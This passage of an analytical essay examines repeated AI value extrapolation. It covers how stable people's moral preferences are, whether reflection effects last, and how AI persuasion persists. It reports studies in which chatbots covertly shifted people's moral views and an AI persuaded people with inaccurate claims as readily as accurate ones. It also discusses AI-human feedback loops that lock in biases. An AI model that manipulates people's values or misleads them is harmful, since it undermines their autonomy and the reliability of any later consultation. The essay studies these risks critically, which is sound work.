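Real people may also react against pressure or split into opposing camps, while values in the model change smoothly and in proportion to each influence. Every simulated user has an assistant and is equally susceptible to it. The settings don't come from measurements of real users, so the model can suggest the direction of an effect but not its size outside the simulation.

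### How long to wait between runs

The speed λ stands in for how often an AI consults people. To look at the interval between runs directly, suppose the assistant's model stays fixed between runs and each run sets it equal to users' current values. With the other settings at their defaults, the equations give the figures below. The last column assumes that each run also misreads people by about 0.1 in a random direction, and shows how far they typically are from where they would otherwise be.

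| Steps between runs | Users' average distance behind conditions | Typical effect of random misreadings |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 20 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

Without any pull, the distance would be 0.04. Short intervals between runs reduce the error from both old records and misreadings, because each has less time to affect people before a new run replaces it. Short intervals would help less against misreadings if successive runs tended to make the same ones.

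The answer changes if the runs themselves are the source of the influence, because more frequent runs leave less time for the bias to fade. Suppose every run adds a bias of 0.1, perhaps because people pay great attention to each new result, and half of any bias fades in ten years as people return to their own views. With a run every ten years, ρ is 0.5 and the error settles at 0.2. With a run every year, ρ is about 0.93 and the error settles at about 1.5. With a run every thirty years, the error settles at about 0.11.

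How long to wait between runs therefore depends on whether the AI influences people mostly by acting during the wait or mostly by announcing and carrying out new results. The AI can consult people often, to keep its picture of them up to date, without acting on every result. It could leave long gaps between major actions so that people have time to recover from each one, and wait longest before taking irreversible actions.

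A more restrained AI can also make up for less frequent runs. In the model, users' distance from conditions depends on the ratio of α to λ, so cutting the pull α from 0.1 to 0.02 reduces that distance to 0.048, the same result as raising λ from 0.1 to 0.5. If the AI provided a few background rules and otherwise left people alone, as Yudkowsky suggests, a long interval between runs would be less dangerous.

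The steps in the model have no fixed length in years, so these figures can't be converted into a recommended number of decades. The simulated population never changes, and the conclusions are limited to periods shorter than a generation. Over longer periods, children grow up knowing only the world that the AI's last result produced. People who remember life before that result can still compare it with life after, which gives a designer some reason to run the next extrapolation while many of them are alive.

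## What studies of people show about asking them again

Nobody appears to have run a value extrapolation twice on the same group of people, so no study has measured how much of one result carries over into the next. The closest work is *ProgressGym*, in which Qiu and colleagues tested methods that keep learning as values change and others that try to anticipate the next change. They used language models in place of people.

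Studies of people cover separate parts of the loop. Researchers have asked people the same moral questions many times, checked whether the effects of reflection last, and measured how long an AI's influence persists. They did not act on people's answers and then ask them again, so these experiments did not test the whole loop.

### How steady people's answers are

If people's answers vary from day to day, two runs will differ even when nothing has happened in between. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, measured this variation with choices about kidney transplants. In each session, participants saw 60 pairs of invented patients and chose which patient in each pair should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as how many years of life they would gain and how many people depended on them. Participants did up to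 ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs were repeated in every session, with the patients and features reordered so that people would be less likely to recognise the pairs.

The team ran two studies and analysed 19 people in one and 52 in the other. In the larger study, nearly everyone agreed on three of the six repeated pairs, and people gave their usual answer to those pairs at least 99% of the time. The other three pairs divided the group, and people gave their usual answer to them 86–88% of the time. At these rates, someone asked one of the divisive questions twice would contradict themselves about one time in five. Only five of the 52 people never changed an answer to any of the six pairs.

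Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the changes. People took longer when their answer differed from their usual one. They also changed their answers most often when their other choices implied that they valued the two patients about equally.

A run depends on what the whole population wants, but Boerstler and colleagues studied only individuals. If people waver independently, most of the wavering cancels out in a large group. On the most evenly divided pair, 53% of answers favoured one patient. Among 52 people, that share would typically be about 4 points from its average on any one occasion, enough to reverse the majority about a quarter of the time. Among a million people, it would typically be only 0.03 points off. The wavering does not cancel out if something moves everyone in the same direction, such as a frightening news story or the AI's own actions.

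Inconsistent answers cause more trouble for an AI that models each person separately. Boerstler and colleagues trained simple statistical models on people's choices, then checked how often two models would choose the same patient. These are the averages for one type of model in the larger study.

| Models compared | How often they agreed |
|---|---|
| The same person in different sessions | 80% |
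| Different people | 73% |
| A fixed rule, applied without error | 89% |

The rule in the last row never changed, so the disagreement there comes only from learning from a small number of answers. This accounts for about half of the disagreement between a person's own sessions. Models of one person in two sessions still differed nearly as much as models of two different people. The comparison isn't quite even, because the models of different people learned from more answers, taken from all their sessions.

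*Moral Change or Noise?*, by Keswani and colleagues, used a similar design with more people. The 404 participants they analysed each completed three to five sessions within two weeks. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6–20% of the time, depending on the pair, and more often when the choice involved more trade-offs. Models trained on sessions further apart also agreed slightly less. If people's answers only varied randomly around fixed values, the length of the gap would make no difference, so this hints at some real change in values, though the correlation is weak (−0.12).

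The team then tested how well AI models could predict each person's choices. They compared 153 people whose answers and apparent decision rules were both unstable with 147 people who were stable in both. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group with models trained on one person at a time, and 5 points higher with a language model trained on everyone's choices together. In three of four tests, errors for the unstable group also grew with the time since training. A record of some people's choices can therefore start to go out of date within days.

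Many of the steadier participants relied on fewer features of the patients as the sessions went on. They may have been getting tired or may have worked out what mattered to them, and their choices alone can't show which.

Asking can also change the answer. Kanwal and Tran review research in which people come to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their original preference was weak or uncertain. So the people who waver most on a question may be the easiest to change by asking it. An AI that asked people directly in its first run would then find slightly firmer views in its second, and could mistake them for views people had held all along.

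Both kidney studies describe the base population and give a rough idea of how far two runs might differ by chance. They can't show where a series of runs would end, because they lasted two weeks and the answers had no consequences. Laypeople were also judging imaginary patients. Of the 1,227 people in the larger study who passed the attention checks, only 404 completed three sessions, and people who keep coming back may be unusually steady or interested.

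### Whether the effects of reflection last

The views people reach on reflection would be a poor guide for an AI if they faded as soon as people stopped reflecting. Deliberative polling, developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, is one of the closest real approximations to extrapolating people's values. Organisers survey a group, give them balanced information, and survey them again. Fishkin and colleagues found in 2021 that people became less hostile to the opposing political party after taking part.

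That is relevant to the step from present to reflective views. This step is much smaller than the one in coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), and the organisers still have to decide what counts as balanced information.

*General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) tested whether the effects of reflection last. In a study of 400 people, those who talked with an AI designed to encourage reflection became more intellectually humble (readier to accept that they might be wrong) than the others. The effect was moderate, about 0.4 standard deviations, and was just as large 14 days later.

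Because an AI led the reflection, this could be evidence that the effects of reflection last or that an AI's influence does. If a run left people readier to doubt their views, they might react more strongly to the next result, which would make it easier both to correct a mistake and to lead people astray. We can't tell which would happen more often from a study of one trait over two weeks.

### Whether simulated people reflect as real people do

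An AI can't put billions of people through a deliberative poll, so it would have to predict how they would change. Some researchers now test whether language models can make such predictions on a small scale, by instructing a model to answer as a particular person would.

Language models reproduce people's current views fairly well. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026) cites a study that built simulated versions of 1,000 people from interviews. The simulations reproduced people's answers almost as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. Because people often change their answers, it would be hard to do much better.

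Changes of view are harder to reproduce. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* simulated 341 participants from an earlier experiment on political beliefs and put the simulations through the same stages. They were more easily influenced than people and tended to change their answers to match those around them. The simulations used only demographic and personality information, so ones with more information about each person might do better.

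In *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026), real and simulated people received the same balanced information. The real people became less hostile to the opposing party, while those simulated by OpenAI's GPT-5.1 became more hostile. Comparing the two groups' opinions only at the start would not have revealed this error.

*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) compared simulated discussions with a real deliberative poll. It concludes that looking like a deliberation, matching the population's views, and changing views in response to what others say are separate properties. A simulated group's opinions could therefore shift during a discussion without the discussion causing the shift.

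For value extrapolation, an error in predicting how people change is probably worse than an error in what they think now. The AI can check its model of people's present views by asking them, but it can't do this for views they would reach only after long reflection. If a method always exaggerated hostility, repeated runs would not remove that bias. These simulations are crude compared with the detailed models of minds that Yudkowsky envisioned, and later systems may not make the same mistakes.

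### How long an AI's influence lasts

Nobody has measured ρ, the share of one run's error that reaches the next, for an extrapolation. Persuasion experiments measure something similar, namely how much of the change an AI causes in people remains some time later.

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, asked 124 people to judge 20 moral dilemmas. A week later, the participants discussed the same dilemmas with a version of GPT-4o and judged them again. The AI argued from moral rules with some participants and from overall consequences with others. Each group moved towards the principles of the AI it had talked to. After two more weeks, the shift towards rules had partly faded but was still clear, and the shift towards consequences had not measurably faded. This experiment had no group without an AI, but repeated judging alone can't explain why the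 two groups moved in different directions. In a second experiment, the shifts carried over to people's views of public policies.

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, had 53 people rate how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale. A chatbot then argued for leniency on acts a person had rated high and for strictness on acts they had rated low. High ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.0 on average, and to 6.8 about two weeks later. Low ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and then to 4.7. The participants found this chatbot no more convincing than a neutral one, so they were probably unaware of its aim.

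When people rate something again, extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle, which is also the direction the chatbot always pushed. Ratings in the control condition started near the middle, so they would have shown little of this effect. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this explanation. But the sample was small and young, and only 47 people came back for the follow-up.

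Researchers have followed political persuasion for longer. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 36–42% of the immediate effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after one month. The longest follow-up is in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI or a human persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. In September 2026, 2,782 participants gave new ratings, typically ten months after their conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

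| Study | What the AI changed | Time until follow-up | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable* | Intellectual humility | 14 days | All of it |
| Teng and colleagues | Ratings of immoral acts | 14–16 days | All of it |
| Lyu and colleagues | Reliance on rules or consequences | Two weeks | Most of it |
| *The Levers of Political Persuasion* | Political views | One month | 36–42% |
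| Hackenburg and colleagues | Political views | 5–10 months | About 14% |

The studies used different AI systems and measured different things, so the table shows only a rough pattern. Most of the effect seems to survive two weeks, so a two-week follow-up is weak evidence about the long term. The fading seems to slow over time. If the effect shrank to 40% of its size each month, about 0.01% would be left after ten months. The 14% that Hackenburg and colleagues found suggests that a small part of the change lasts much longer than the rest.

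A single conversation would therefore have little effect on a run ten years later. But many people talk to AI systems often. Suppose someone has a persuasive conversation every month, and each conversation keeps 40% of its effect after one month and 14% after ten. After eleven conversations, the latest has its full effect and each of the other ten keeps between 14% and 40%. Together they would have between 2.4 and 5 times the effect of one conversation. This assumes that later conversations are as persuasive as the first, which is doubtful, because people who have already changed their minds have less left to change. Hackenburg and colleagues also think the consequences may depend on how often people talk to AI.

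The team also studied why the AI was so persuasive. It made about 37 factual claims per conversation, but only about 12 when the team limited it to the length and speed of human messages. Under those limits, it was no more persuasive than elite debaters whom the team had coached. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. Whether people thought their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false, with a correlation of 0.05.

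Before a second run, a designer therefore couldn't rely on people to say whether the AI had misled them. Someone would have to check what the AI had told them, so a test for false beliefs would be more useful than a test of whether people feel deceived.

The AIs in these experiments tried to persuade people in conversations that then ended. An AI that ended ageing might influence people's values without ever arguing with anyone, and people would go on living in the changed world. The decay in these studies is therefore a poor guide to how quickly that influence would fade, if it faded at all.

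### Feedback between people and AI systems

Studies of persuasion cover only half of the loop between people and AI, because the AI doesn't learn from the people it has changed. Experiments by Glickman and Sharot in 2024 suggested that biases can grow when people and AI systems influence each other. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) cite these experiments in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* but point out that much of the evidence for such loops comes from artificial laboratory tasks, such as sorting images into two categories. They study the loop with a mathematical model, a simulation and records of real conversations.

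In the mathematical model, one AI and many users try to estimate the same unknown number. Each user makes new measurements, which contain random errors. The AI learns from the users' opinions, and the users learn from the AI's. The users treat the AI's opinion as independent evidence, although it is partly based on their own earlier opinions. They therefore count the same evidence twice, and the AI then learns from their increased confidence.

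Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives to each user's opinion, relative to its own, and λ₂ the weight each user gives to the AI's. With n users, the result depends on

n × λ₁ × λ₂.

If the number of users multiplied by the weights in both directions is above 1, the whole group becomes certain of a wrong answer. If it is 1 or less, the users eventually find the right one. With 100 users, weights of 0.1 in both directions give exactly 1. Above 1, confidence from double counting grows exponentially while new evidence arrives at a steady rate, so chance errors in the early measurements outweigh everything the group learns later. Qiu, He and colleagues add that people probably give less weight to any one opinion as the group grows, so a large group won't necessarily become certain of a wrong answer.

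The number in this model has a correct value, and it isn't clear that human values do. But double counting would be a problem either way, because an AI that treated each run as fresh evidence of what people want would partly be counting its own earlier results. It could reduce the problem by giving less weight to views it had already influenced, if it could identify them.

In the simulation, 100 agents hold opinions on a controversial question and consult an authority. A small language model, GPT-4.1 Nano, plays both the agents and the authority. The agents believe the authority is an expert, but its opinion is a summary of their own. The team tried four questions from an online debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. On all four, the agents' opinions ended up close together near one extreme.

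Real people would probably converge less than the simulated agents did. The agents had instructions about how much to trust the authority, and *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* found that language models are more easily influenced by others than people are. The agents also received no new evidence from the world, and in the mathematical model such evidence helps the users when trust is low.

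The conversation records come from 167,062 people who used a free ChatGPT site over a year. The team measured the variety of subjects in their messages, focusing on morality, politics and religion. If the loop narrows people's ideas, that variety should fall over time, and it should start falling faster when a new version of the model, trained on newer human data, replaces an old one.

On the main measure, variety fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5. At all three switches to a new version that the team could test, the trend in variety turned downwards. When the team followed the most active users individually, all six measures of variety fell after new versions, but only two of the falls were statistically significant.

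This is the only evidence here from the loop in ordinary life. But someone can write about fewer subjects without changing their values. The team calls the evidence early-stage because they don't know why variety dropped. The companies also weren't extrapolating anyone's values. Even if the drops are real, a year of records can't show whether variety would keep falling, level off or recover.

### Asking the public how AI should behave

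AI companies have asked the public how their models should behave, for example in Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI project and OpenAI's collective alignment work in 2025. These exercises collect people's current views instead of extrapolating them. If a company repeated one after its models had adopted the results, it would have something close to a real outer loop.

A change between two rounds would be hard to interpret. Suppose a company asks 1,000 people whether its model should follow some rule, and half say yes. If it asks 1,000 different people a year later, the result could differ by about 4 points by chance. If it asks the same people, the result could differ by about 3 points because of the kind of wavering Boerstler and colleagues found on divisive questions.

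Hackenburg and colleagues measured an influence of 1.9 points on average agreement, on a scale from 0 to 100, after several months. An influence that small could easily go unnoticed. If people's ratings typically lie about 30 points from the average, two groups of 1,000 could differ by about 2.6 points by chance. With 10,000 people in each round, the chance difference would fall to about 0.8 points, making a small shift easier to detect.

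Even if a company detected a shift, the AI might not have caused it, because people's views also change with the news and their own experience. The company could compare its users with people who had never used an AI system, but the two groups would probably have held different views from the start. It would learn more by randomly choosing which users got a model based on the first round's results, then asking all the users again.
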